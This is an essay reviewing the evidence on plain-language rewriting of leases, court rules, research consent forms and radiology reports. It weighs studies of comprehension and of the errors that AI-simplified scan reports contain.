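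Kimble's strongest claim is that plain language "lays bare the ambiguities" that traditional drafting hides. The bracketed definition in the invented clause is one example, and real leases contain similar problems. *Can contracts be both plain and precise?* (Siebörger and Adendorff, 2011) reproduces a page from a lease that requires a tenant who "has kept pets, subject to the Lessor's approval in writing" to have the interior fumigated before leaving. It is unclear whether this covers a tenant who kept a dog without asking. Read literally, it may not, which would reward the tenant for breaking the rule. A lawyer can copy the sentence into new leases for years without noticing the ambiguity, but anyone who splits it into two sentences has to decide whether that tenant is covered.

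Siebörger and Adendorff also had their redrafts compared with the original for legal force, which the US experiments had not done. They redrafted the page in three stages, changing the vocabulary, then the grammar, then the layout. A senior advocate with long experience of contract law compared all three versions with the original and marked where the legal force might differ. There were differences, but the researchers concluded that further small changes could easily remove them. A test of one page by one advocate can't establish that this always works. The result fits what the Law Reform Commission of Victoria said about its own plain version of a statute, which was that if the redrafters had missed a detail, they could add it without going back to the old style. However, somebody has to spot the omission before the text takes effect.

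Other evidence that plainer legal text is also more precise is weaker. In a comparison published by the State Bar of Michigan, lawyers graded the plainer of two leases at 76 for legal effectiveness and the other at 59. But these were separate leases, not versions of the same one, so the plainer lease may have scored higher because a better lawyer wrote it.

Testing a draft on its users can expose faults that rewriting alone would miss. One instruction on a US tax form for people who had sold a home was to subtract line 9f from line 8a. The wording was plain, but the form had no instruction for people who hadn't needed to fill in line 9f. The Document Design Center, a research group in Washington, found the gap by watching where users got stuck, and added a sentence to cover it.

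### Restyling the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure

The US federal courts made one of the largest attempts to rewrite law without changing its meaning. A committee of judges, lawyers and academics, with Kimble as a drafting consultant, rewrote all of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts. The new text took effect on December 1, 2007. In its official notes to rule after rule, the committee wrote that the changes were "intended to be stylistic only".

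Even the date of the restyled rules could have changed the law. Under the statute that authorises the rules, a new rule overrides earlier laws that conflict with it. Reissuing all the rules on one day would have made them newer than every existing statute, including those Congress had passed to displace an old rule. The committee therefore added Rule 86(b), under which the restyling does not affect which law counts as newer.

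The rewriting did expose errors in the old text. Under Rule 55(a), the court clerk had to record a default against a party who failed to "plead or otherwise defend as provided by these rules". A party in default can lose the case. Taken literally, the rule applied even to defendants who had shown that they meant to fight the case, if they had done so in a way the rules didn't describe. Courts had refused to read it that way. The committee deleted "as provided by these rules" and explained that the shorter text reflected the rule's actual meaning. The deletion corrected the error, and people without a lawyer could now learn the real rule by reading the text.

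The redrafting of Rule 56 went less well. The rule deals with summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because there is no genuine dispute about any important fact. Under the old rule, judgment "shall be rendered" in this situation. The committee had banned "shall" from the new rules because it can mean "must", "may" or something else, so the redrafters had to choose a replacement.

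The committee could not replace "shall" in the summary judgment rule without choosing between two Supreme Court opinions issued on the same day in 1986. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, the Court said that a judge could still deny summary judgment if there was reason to think a full trial would be better. In *Celotex v. Catrett*, it said that the rule "mandates" summary judgment. The committee chose "should", which fitted *Anderson*, over "must", which fitted *Celotex*. In its note, the committee cited a 1948 decision as authority for the judge's discretion and added that judges would seldom use it.

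The argument resumed in 2008, when the committee published further changes to Rule 56 and asked for comments. The comments persuaded it that neither word was suitable, and "shall" went back into the rule in December 2010. According to the note on that amendment, the word had acquired significance over decades of use, and removing it had created "an unacceptable risk of changing the summary-judgment standard".

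This case supports Kimble's view of redrafting in one respect, because the search for a plainer word exposed a disagreement that "shall" had hidden. But the committee had promised not to change the law, so it had no authority to settle the disagreement and had to keep the ambiguous word. This doesn't help a person without a lawyer, who will probably read "shall" as an order and won't learn from the rule that some courts have read it differently. To help that reader, the committee would have had to say openly that the courts had not settled the point, much as Blank and Osofsky want the IRS to do in its guidance.

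A smaller error lasted much longer. Parties who receive court papers by post get three extra days to respond. In 2005, before the restyling, the committee tried to clarify how to count those days and replaced a reference to service "upon the party" with the shorter "after service". The new wording could also cover the party that sent the papers, which could then give itself three extra days by using the post. This was unintended, but the committee did not correct it until 2016, even though federal procedure has thousands of expert readers with a professional interest in every word. A similar error in an ordinary lease could easily go unnoticed, because the lease may have no expert readers after it is signed.

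### Legal text simplified by AI

An AI system can rewrite a lease in seconds, and few tenants will pay a lawyer to compare the result with the original. Researchers have estimated how often AI-simplified scan reports contain errors, but no comparable estimate seems to exist for contracts or statutes.

Developers often use automatic scores to estimate how much of a text's meaning has survived simplification, but on French legal text the existing scores did not pass two basic checks that required them to score identical sentences at 100% and unrelated sentences at 0%. Small differences in legal effect are much harder to detect. For example, "The tenant loses the deposit" and "the landlord may keep the deposit" are about the same people and the same money, and differ only in whether the landlord has a choice.

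The closest available test, *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), measured whether AI models could find faults planted in contracts, not whether they could simplify the text. The faults included missing terms, vague wording, defined terms used inconsistently and sections that contradicted each other, any of which a careless redraft could introduce. The models often missed the subtler faults. Newer models may do better, and a model checking a redraft would also have the original text for comparison.

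A checker that has both texts can still miss an important omission. Suppose a tenant pastes the invented clause into a chatbot, which replies, "If your rent is two weeks late, you lose your deposit." This is true, and most people would call it a good summary, but it leaves out that other late payments can also forfeit the deposit. A second model might approve it too, since the clause does mention rent, fourteen days and a lost deposit. To catch the omission, it would have to recognize that the deposit depends on "any sum" and that the clause defines "the Rent" more narrowly. If the tenant is short of money that month, they might pay the rent on time but put off the water bill, and so risk losing the deposit.

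## Shortening consent forms and testing what readers understand

Most readers in the contract experiments did not intend to sign anything. Researchers have tested shorter consent forms on people who were actually deciding whether to join a medical trial, with more than 4,000 in the largest study. These studies show whether readers understand a shorter form, but provide little evidence about whether they would notice a mistake in it.

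### What a consent form must contain

The Common Rule, the US policy on federally funded research with people, lists the things researchers must explain before someone agrees to take part. These include the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, the other treatments available, and how confidential records will be handled. Researchers must also tell people that they can refuse or leave. Sponsors and universities add their own legal wording, which makes the forms longer. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, note that forms for late-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words.

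In 2017, the US health department (HHS) and other agencies revised the Common Rule in *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*. The revision added a requirement that consent forms open with a "concise and focused presentation" of the key information most likely to help people understand "why one might or might not want to participate" (quoted in the trade publication Clinical Leader, 2024).

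This is close to listing the reader's decisions and the facts that would change them. But the requirement covers only the opening, so the rest of the form can be as long as before. Emanuel and colleagues warn that people who get a short summary with a standard form routinely ignore the full form. Those people are likely to miss any risk that the summary leaves out.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own consent rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) proposed aligning these rules with the Common Rule, including its key information requirement. FDA's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* (2024), written jointly with the health department, recommends ways to meet that requirement. It is a nonbinding draft marked "Not for implementation". FDA's *OCMO Guidance Agenda*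 for 2026 includes it in the guidance the agency expects to issue in 2026 or 2027.

### The START trial

START was an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. It randomly assigned participants, who still had plenty of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys), to start HIV medicines at once or wait. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues used START to compare a standard form of 5,927 words with a concise one of 1,821, which was 69% shorter. The concise form had simpler words and sentences, less repetition, and more tables and lists, but its reading grade was only slightly lower, at 9.2 instead of 10.3. Deeper changes were difficult because sponsors and review committees worried about legal compliance and about giving people less information.

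The researchers used cluster randomisation, assigning the forms to clinics rather than to individual patients. Of the 154 sites, 77 gave everyone the standard form and 77 gave everyone the concise one. If a clinic had used both, a nurse who knew the standard form might have passed on its details to patients who got the concise one, making the forms' effects look more alike than they were. But patients at one clinic share staff and often have similar backgrounds, so 100 patients from one clinic provide less information than 100 patients from 100 clinics.

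After signing, 4,229 people filled in a questionnaire. The main question asked how the researchers would decide who went into which group. The right answer, "a random method like flipping a coin", was given by 82.0% of people at the standard-form sites and 80.2% at the concise-form sites. Sites had between 1 and 326 participants, so a few large sites could sway these percentages. After adjustment for differences between sites, the share of right answers was 0.75 percentage points higher with the concise form.

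Grady and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether the concise form was much worse. They decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 7.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 3.7 points worse to 5.2 points better. The concise form passed because the largest loss in that range was within the limit. A much smaller trial might have produced an interval from 12 points worse to 10 points better. There would still have been "no significant difference", but the form would have failed the non-inferiority test because a loss of more than 7.5 points would have remained plausible.

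The median score on all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups. This result is less precise, since the interval extended 1.7 questions either way, about a tenth of the test. Fewer readers of the concise form found it too long (10.7% versus 19.2%). In both groups, 98.9% were satisfied with how they had learned about the trial, although almost one person in five had signed without understanding that their treatment would be chosen at random.

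Education made much more difference than the form did. Among people who had not finished high school, 73% answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 93% of those with postgraduate education. People also did better at sites that always posted the form to them before the visit (86% against 78%), but those sites may have been better run in other ways.

START is good evidence that clinics can use a much shorter form without making people worse at answering these questions. It doesn't show that the missing 4,106 words were useless, because staff may have explained some of the content in conversation, and removing a fact that no question tested wouldn't lower the score.

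Two smaller studies also found no difference. *Comprehension and Informed Consent* (Stunkel, Benson and colleagues, 2010) found that 138 research volunteers scored about the same with a standard form as with a concise one. Krishnamurti and Argo asked potential participants which information mattered to them and built forms around the answers. The new forms were 86% shorter, and 118 people with severe asthma understood them as well as the originals, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

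### Trials in which nobody was enrolling

Three recent trials asked people to read a consent form for a study they were not going to join. This design removes the influence of staff from the comparison, but it also gives readers much less reason to care what the form says.

Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, rewrote four sections of a consent form for a colorectal cancer trial, lowering the reading grade from 12.3 to 8.2. They tested both versions on 192 adults in Georgia, who judged 15 statements true or false. The average score rose from 9.15 with the original to 10.53 with the simplified version. About half of the participants improved, and 15% did worse. Guessing would earn an average of 7.5, so readers of the original were not far above chance.

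The average gain was 0.68 times the standard deviation of the individual gains (Cohen's d = 0.68). Most trials divide by the spread of scores between people instead, which would give about 0.5 here. The reported section scores for the simplified form add up to only 9.69, which would make the gain about half a statement instead of the reported 1.4. The significance test and the regression both fit the larger gain, so the mistake is probably in the section scores.

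Emanuel and colleagues started with a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial. They made a 14-page version with simpler wording, risk tables and timelines, and a three-page version adapted from the FDA's draft template for a summary. They randomly assigned each of 334 members of a US survey panel to read one of the three forms. Participants read online, could not turn back a page, and answered 14 questions from memory.

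| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew that chance decided the treatment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form scored almost two questions higher than readers of the long form and about one and a half higher than readers of the short form. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that the short and long forms produced the same level of comprehension, but they did not set a non-inferiority limit, so it is safer to say that they found no clear difference. The study also did not test the FDA's template as the agency intended it, because the FDA wants the summary to come before a full form, not to replace it.

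In *Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms*, Lord, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) gave parents of children in a Montreal hospital either a standard or a simplified consent form for an imaginary trial of a made-up diabetes drug. The children did not have diabetes. Parents had 24 hours to read the form and then answered 25 questions without it. Of the 135 who read the whole form, 55.7% of those with the simplified version scored at least 75%, compared with 46.2% of those with the standard one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

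That comparison is weak. The researchers had planned for only 15% of the standard group to pass, and with so few parents the true difference could be from about 7 percentage points worse to 26 better. The "RR" of 0.68 in their table is an odds ratio; the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.83. The average scores, 17.87 with the simplified form and 17.75 with the standard one, are more informative. The confidence interval for their difference rules out a gain of more than about 1.3 questions, or 5% of the test. Feinberg and colleagues found a gain of 9% of the test, and Emanuel and colleagues found one of almost 14% with the medium form.

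### Why the results differ

Conversation with staff could explain the START result. Staff at about half of the START sites usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial, so a nurse may have told people that chance decided their treatment, whichever form they had. In the panel study, which had no nurse, 57% of people with the long form understood this, compared with 82% of people with START's standard form. The two trials used different forms and questions, so the comparison is weak evidence. Conversation can't explain the result in Montreal, where the researchers refused to answer questions about the form and the simplified version still didn't help.

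It also doesn't seem to matter much whether readers faced a real decision. Patients joining START gained nothing from a simpler form, and neither did the Montreal parents, who knew the study was fake.

In some trials, the tests may have been too easy to reveal a gain. START participants had a median score of 13 out of 16, which left them less room to improve than Feinberg's readers had. Lord and colleagues note that about half of the parents in their trial had completed university studies, which would also raise scores. But the parents got only about 58% on six questions about the drug with either form, so they had plenty of room to improve.

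The amount of rewording fits the results better:

| Trial and form | Words cut | Reading grade | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues, concise | 69% | 10.3 to 9.2 | No difference |
| Lord and colleagues, simplified | 45% | 11–12 for both | No difference |
| Feinberg and colleagues, simplified | 51% in the one section they print | 12.3 to 8.2 | 61% to 70% |
| Emanuel and colleagues, medium | 44% | 10.7 to 6.0 | 66% to 79% |
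| Emanuel and colleagues, short | 81% | 10.7 to 5.3 | 66% to 69%, not significant |

Comprehension scores rose clearly only in the trials where the reading level fell by more than four grades. The Montreal form lost almost half its words but stayed just as hard to read, partly because about a third of the simplified English version was standard Quebec legal clauses that the researchers were not allowed to change. The trials differ in many other ways, so the drop in reading level is only a plausible explanation for the difference in scores. The reading level is probably a rough sign of how thoroughly each form was rewritten.

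Cutting content seems to have a separate effect. Emanuel's medium and short forms were about equally easy to read, but the short one had 65% fewer words and its readers scored ten points lower. Some of them may have understood the whole form but missed questions whose answers had been cut. The asthma forms were cut even more without any measured loss, perhaps because patients had helped choose what stayed. That result would be less impressive if the test mainly covered the topics those patients had chosen.

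Ezekiel Emanuel also worked on START and the 2010 study, so the differing findings do not come from opposing groups of researchers. He and his colleagues now argue that staff conversations and legal boilerplate hid the effect of the form in earlier trials. That is a good reason to test forms without staff, but patients in real trials usually talk to someone, so better wording may help them less than it helps people in an online panel.

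### What a high score can miss

Grady and colleagues print the risk sections of both START forms, so readers can compare them risk by risk. The standard section has 616 words and the concise one has 211.

| Standard risk section | Concise risk section |
|---|---|
| Without HIV medicines, CD4 cells "will probably" drop | A drop is one of the "possible risks" |
| A low CD4 count may lead to AIDS symptoms "or other serious illnesses" | It may lead to HIV symptoms or AIDS |
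| Resistance may leave fewer medicines to choose from later | Resistance may develop |
| Someone at home or work may notice the medicines and learn that you have HIV | Missing |
| A blood test can, rarely, cause a blood clot where the needle enters | Missing |
| Missing | Some of the questions may cause discomfort |

The risk of a blood clot probably wouldn't change anyone's decision, since patients have similar blood tests in their usual care. But the risk that someone notices the medicines might lead a man who hasn't told his family he has HIV to decline, since he could be randomly assigned to the group that starts treatment at once. Unless another part of the concise form or a member of staff mentioned this risk, he could answer every question about the form correctly and never learn of it. Ethics committees approved both forms, which contained all the required elements of consent.

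The concise form is also better than the standard one in places. In the standard form, people read that a high level of virus may make them more likely to infect others, and then that HIV medicines do "not necessarily affect" their ability to transmit the virus. Later research showed that effective treatment prevents sexual transmission. The concise form keeps the warning about untreated HIV and drops the misleading sentence about treatment. But a patient who read both the warning and that sentence might have noticed that they seemed to conflict and asked about it.

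In the Georgia study, the purpose section of the original cancer form listed a tumour biopsy and two PET-CT scans that patients would need. The simplified section mentions neither. A complete form would normally also describe them under procedures, but someone who read only the simplified section could think that joining meant little more than taking an extra drug.

A comprehension test can't reveal losses like these, because answers are marked against the form. Suppose a typing error changes the risk of serious bleeding from 3 in 100 to 3 in 1,000. A reader who answers "3 in 1,000" is marked correct, and if more people understand the form, more of them will believe the wrong number.

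Readers in Feinberg's test had to reject false statements, but "false" meant that a statement disagreed with the consent form, so they could do this by remembering the form without questioning it. The published scores also combine true and false statements, so a higher total could come entirely from accepting more of the true ones. A test of error detection would need mistakes planted in the form itself.

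The panel study offers indirect evidence that some readers notice when a whole topic is thinly covered. In that study, 14.5% of people with the short form wanted more information about study procedures, compared with 2.9% of those with the long form. But 78% of the short-form group felt they had received all the information they wanted, even though their form had less than a fifth of the words. Feeling well informed was no guide to understanding, since more than nine in ten people felt that way with all three forms, including the one whose readers got a third of the answers wrong.

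Willingness to join is another poor measure of a consent form. ILCN, a lung cancer news outlet, describes a study in which 240 volunteers with cancer read either a 2,000-word or a 6,000-word form. Of those who read the shorter form, 84% were willing to join, compared with 73% of those who read the longer one. The shorter form may have removed either needless worry or a good reason to refuse. In the panel study, by contrast, 29% of long-form readers were likely to join, compared with about 19% of the others, although this difference could have been due to chance.

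A researcher who asks an AI system to shorten a consent form needs to make the same comparison as in the START table. A reviewer would list every risk in the study protocol and mark whether the shortened form keeps, weakens or omits each one. The list should come from the protocol because the existing consent form may already be incomplete.

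## Comparing a simplified medical report with the original

A hospital can check a simplified consent form once and then give it to hundreds of people, but a scan report describes one patient on one day, so each simplified version needs its own check. The patient usually can't check it against the original herself, because she needed the simplified version to understand the report.

### Going through a report claim by claim

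The reviewer first splits the original report into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself, and marks each one as kept, omitted or changed in the simplified version. The reviewer then traces every claim in the simplified version back to the original. Any claim without a counterpart there is an addition. Additions are easy to miss without this second pass because they aren't on the list of claims from the original. Finally, the reviewer grades each fault by what could happen to a patient who believed the simplified version.

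Suppose a woman who has had bowel cancer goes for a follow-up scan, and the radiologist writes this (invented) report:

> Compared with March: 9 mm lesion in the left lobe of the liver, unchanged. Metastasis cannot be excluded. No enlarged lymph nodes. Small gallstone. Recommend liver MRI within six weeks.

An AI system turns it into this:

> There is a small spot, about 9 mm across, in the left part of your liver. The scan did not show any spread of your cancer. Your lymph nodes are not enlarged. Spots like this are common and usually harmless. Your doctor may suggest another scan.

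| Source | Simplified version | Mark | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm lesion in the left lobe of the liver | Small spot, about 9 mm, in the left part of the liver | Kept | None |
| Unchanged since March | Missing | Omitted | Moderate: she may think the spot is new |
| Metastasis cannot be excluded | Spread was not found | Changed | Severe: she may think the scan ruled it out |
| No enlarged lymph nodes | Lymph nodes not enlarged | Kept | None |
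| Small gallstone | Missing | Omitted | Minor, unless she has stomach pain |
| Liver MRI recommended | Doctor may suggest another scan | Changed | Moderate: the MRI sounds optional |
| Within six weeks | Missing | Omitted | Severe: she won't know when to chase it |
| Missing | Such spots are common and usually harmless | Added | Moderate: less reassuring for someone who has had cancer |

The radiologist meant that the scan couldn't show whether there was a metastasis, but the patient will read "was not found" as meaning that the scan ruled one out. A hurried reviewer might let the phrase through because it is literally true that nobody found a metastasis. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed uncertainty among the known risks of these rewrites.

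Four of the faults (the metastasis, the optional scan, the missing deadline and the harmless spots) all increase the risk that the patient won't ring if no MRI appointment arrives. A reviewer who grades each fault separately should therefore also consider them together before deciding how serious they are overall.

A simplified report can give a finding the wrong emphasis even when every claim is marked "kept". In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists each assessed 30 summaries. The researchers had told the model not to downplay or exaggerate anything, but the neuroradiologists noted underplayed findings in 18% of their assessments, including blocked arteries and compressed nerves. They noted missing information in 5%. One summary called a vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your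 neck".

### Thirty-eight studies of simplified scan reports

The review by Alabed and colleagues, which found that lay readers' ratings of their own understanding nearly doubled, also pooled clinicians' ratings of the simplified reports. On a scale of 1 to 5, clinicians gave the reports 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. They gave lower scores for suitability for release to patients (3.93) and for having no potential for harm (3.79), though few studies asked about either.

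Simplified reports can have a high average score for accuracy even if a few are dangerous. If clinicians gave 99 reports a 5 and one dangerous report a 1, the average would be 4.96. Error counts are more useful than averages. The review gives pooled rates of 7.2% for errors of any kind and 0.9%, or about one report in 110, for clinically significant errors.

The lower figure comes from two studies, which found 38 such reports among 4,037. The higher figure comes from 13 studies, which found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports (4.5%), though their results differed widely. The pooled estimate is higher than this because the statistical method gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports. Neither figure reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

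Clinicians rated GPT-4's simplified reports as more accurate than those of the older GPT-3.5 (4.77 versus 4.09). None of the 38 studies evaluated simplified reports in routine use.

### The Munich trial

A more informative trial appeared a week after Alabed and colleagues ended their search. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT* (2025), Prucker and colleagues gave 200 adults with cancer a report on their own routine CT scan. Half received the standard report, and the other half received a version that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed.

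The researchers assigned the two versions alternately. This is weaker than random assignment, because staff who know which version comes next can influence who gets it, even without meaning to. The trial was also open-label, so patients could know which kind of report they had when they rated it.

These weaknesses probably can't explain differences this large. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two. According to the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), 80% of patients with the simplified report found it easy to understand, compared with 9% of those with the standard one, and 82% found it helpful, compared with 29%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of a better comprehension rating were 13 times as high with the simplified report. Patients rated their own understanding on seven-point scales,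 and the trial didn't test whether they knew what the scan had shown, so this result doesn't mean they understood 13 times as much.

Radiologists also compared the simplified reports with the originals and graded the faults. There were 100 simplified reports, so the numbers are also percentages.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Omissions | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
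| Inappropriate additions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Some reports may have had more than one kind of fault, so between 7 and 16 of the 100 were faulty, and between 4 and 8 had a severe fault. These rates look much worse than the 0.9% in the review, but the sample is small. Four severe cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 10%.

The patients did not see these faults, because radiologists checked the reports first and corrected them where necessary. The trial therefore shows the gains from AI simplification with expert review, and can't show what would happen without it. Without review, patients would probably have rated the reports just as highly, since they can't tell that a finding is missing, so high ratings aren't evidence that a hospital can do without the radiologist. Yee's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* quotes the team's condition for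 using these models, "provided that expert review mechanisms are maintained".

Even experts have to decide what counts as a fault. In an example the university published, the radiologist had noted a small pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. The AI version kept this, dropped two normal findings about the heart and added, "This is a common finding". That sentence would count as an addition in a strict claim-by-claim comparison, and in a cancer patient such fluid is sometimes a sign that the disease has spread. The team apparently did not object, since the caption to what looks like the same example in Yee's article states that the text contains no errors.

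### Other models and other ways of counting

In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026) had three models from June 2024 simplify the same 60 fictional German reports. Two radiologists looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as naming the wrong kind of cancer. Twenty-one lay people rated how understandable the texts were, without knowing which model had written them.

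| Version | Average rating, out of 5 | Reports with a potentially harmful error, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | Not assessed |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70b | 4.3 | 5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.1 | 6 |

GPT-4o made no harmful errors in 60 reports and Llama-3-70b made them in one report out of twelve, yet the difference in their ratings could easily be due to chance. A hospital that chose between the two by asking patients which text was clearer would have had almost no basis for its choice. GPT-4o's result doesn't prove that it is safe, because a model that makes a harmful error in 5% of reports would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in 60.

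The simplified texts were four to five times as long as the originals, which averaged 56 words. Much of the extra length in such rewrites is definitions and explanations, each of which adds a claim that could be wrong. A simplified report may therefore be no quicker to check than the original.

Counts of omissions vary even more than counts of errors. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, radiologists judged 97 of 100 simplified colorectal cancer reports accurate. They found no omission that mattered for the cancer or called for action, but 39 of the reports left out a minor finding such as a kidney cyst, so the omission rate is either 39% or zero, depending on whether minor findings count. The three inaccurate reports were more worrying than a reader would expect from a 97% accuracy rate. One implied that the patient had already had surgery,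 one described thickening after an operation as a return of the cancer, and one described a thickened bladder wall as the disease getting worse.

Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, found similar faults in simplified CT reports at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. GPT-4 wrote short summaries and full-length simplified versions of 60 reports. One version described bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs as "lung cancer spots", which could make a patient think she had a second cancer. One summary left out lymphangitis, which in someone with cancer can mean the disease is spreading through the lymph vessels.

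Radiologists rated the summaries as more accurate for lung cancer but the full-length versions as more accurate for bowel cancer. Patient representatives preferred the full-length versions overall, but they saw only reports that radiologists had rated highly for accuracy.

All these models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but newer studies don't show how many fewer. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) compared three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and then tested reports with 800 patients, but it focused on readability and comprehension. RT Medical, a company that sells medical software, describes an Emory University study in which GPT-5 explained patients' own reports to them, but the gain was in self-reported comprehension. A hospital that wants an error rate for a current model will probably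 have to count the errors itself.

### What patients understand and what they decide

Readers still understand simplified versions better when researchers test them with questions about the content instead of relying on self-ratings. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers answered 62% of questions correctly with the original medical documents and 82% with the simplified ones. For CT reports, scores rose from 69% to 88%. Scores for pathology reports improved least, from 51% to 61%, and that difference could be due to chance.

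The four patients who read ChatGPT's summaries in the neuroradiology study had to name the main point of each report, and the researchers compared their answers with a radiologist's. Agreement rose from 60% with the original report to 74% with the summary. The patients felt confident about nearly all the summaries, so they must often have been confident while missing the main point. In 6% of cases, the patient's answer was further from the radiologist's after they read the summary than before.

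This is a better test than marking answers against the rewrite. Under that method, a patient who answered "no spread" after reading the summary of the liver scan would get full marks.

RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes the study that came closest to measuring decisions. In that survey, Serna and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco asked 1,815 US adults to imagine receiving three lung cancer screening reports: one that was clear, one that showed no cancer but had complicated incidental findings, and one that was highly suspicious for cancer. People read each original and then a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked. After reading the summaries, more of them said they would wait for a scheduled appointment rather than contact their doctor the same day.

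According to *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, this shift was largest for the complicated scan without cancer and smaller for the suspicious one, which is roughly what a doctor would hope for. However, anxiety also fell for the suspicious scan, and some people still chose the wrong next step when a scan required action. Part of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice, since everyone saw the original report first.

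The volunteers had nothing at stake, and the summaries they read were accurate. If an accurate summary can persuade people to wait, an inaccurate one presumably can too. The woman with the spot on her liver would feel calmer and be less likely to ring, which could delay her diagnosis. Neither the survey nor the Munich trial followed patients to see whether anyone came to harm.

### The errors that get past the reviewer

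Suppose a hospital simplifies 1,000 reports and 6% of the simplified versions contain a factual error, as in Munich. A reviewer who catches 80% of those 60 faulty versions corrects 48, and the other 12 reach patients.

The 80% catch rate is an assumption. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors when they double-check ordinary reports. At a catch rate of 90%, 6 of the 60 errors would get through. But reviewing a simplified report is a different task, and reviewers may approve reassuring everyday English more readily than a colleague's clinical prose.

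With omissions and additions included as well as factual errors, the 1,000 reports would have 160 faults at the Munich rates, and a review that catches 80% of them would miss 32. The number missed could be higher because omissions are hard to spot. A reviewer who reads only the simplified version would not notice that the six-week deadline is missing.

The comparison also takes time. If each report takes two minutes to check, 1,000 reports take more than 33 hours, and the reviewer comes across a factual error about once every 33 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues say that adding this work wouldn't be feasible under current staffing pressures, and Alabed and colleagues think it may be impractical in most radiology departments. If the model made a tenth as many errors, the reviewer would come across one only every five or six hours and might well stop checking carefully. Even so, fewer errors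 would reach patients, because a reviewer who missed half of them would let through only 3 per 1,000 reports.

A department that can't check everything could start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were wrong. In the liver report, these are the uncertain diagnosis, the recommended MRI and its deadline. Checking three claims instead of eight would save time and make the reviewer less likely to skim past an important one. This approach is untested, and it would miss an invented diagnosis elsewhere in the text.

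The patient is unlikely to find the remaining 12 errors if she has only the simplified version, but she might find some of them by comparing it with the original. Even if she has never heard of a metastasis, she could notice that "cannot be excluded" in one text doesn't match "was not found" in the other. She wouldn't notice a missing mention of lymphangitis unless she knew the word was important. In the neuroradiology study, patients wanted both texts in 67% of responses and only the summary in 26%. Patients with only the summary couldn't make even this limited check.

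Her own doctor is better placed to make the comparison. The doctor who ordered the scan normally reads the original, so the MRI may go ahead regardless of the simplified version. But the doctor may never see that version, and so won't know that the patient has been reassured. Asking "What did you take from the report?" at the next appointment would reveal many of these errors, but not if the patient had decided from the summary that she didn't need an appointment.

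### Mistakes that were already in the report

A claim-by-claim comparison misses a mistake that both texts share, as with the swapped kidneys. If the spot is in the right lobe of the liver but the radiologist wrote "left", the first row of the table is still marked "kept", and the reviewer would need the images or an earlier report to find the error.

Such mistakes may be about as common as the ones simplification introduces. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates in the radiology reports of busy Chinese hospitals as high as 15% to 20%, and says that 3% to 5% of those errors could delay a diagnosis or cause harm. At those rates, 1,000 reports would contain 150 to 200 errors, including about 5 to 10 of that kind.

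An AI system may not notice the mistake while rewriting the report. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted errors in copies of 256 real reports, making 1,024 flawed versions, and asked two models directly whether each contained an error. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the Munich trial, flagged 54%. For MRI reports that put a finding in the wrong place, the figures were 49% and 34%.

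Even these numbers may overstate how well the models detect errors, because every report in the test had an error and nobody measured how often the models raised false alarms on correct ones. The models were also told to look for errors, which made their task easier than that of a simplifier who is asked only for a plain version.

Simplification can also remove the evidence of a mistake. In one of the planted errors, the conclusion of a lung cancer report changed from "stable" to "progressive", while the findings still described cancer that had not grown. A doctor who reads the whole report can notice the contradiction. If an AI system simplifies only the conclusion, the patient reads that her cancer has grown and has no reason to doubt it. A longer version that kept the findings would preserve the contradiction, but she would have to notice it among several paragraphs of explanation. It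 would be safer for the system to report the contradiction to the radiologist, who can look at the scan again, before it writes anything for the patient.

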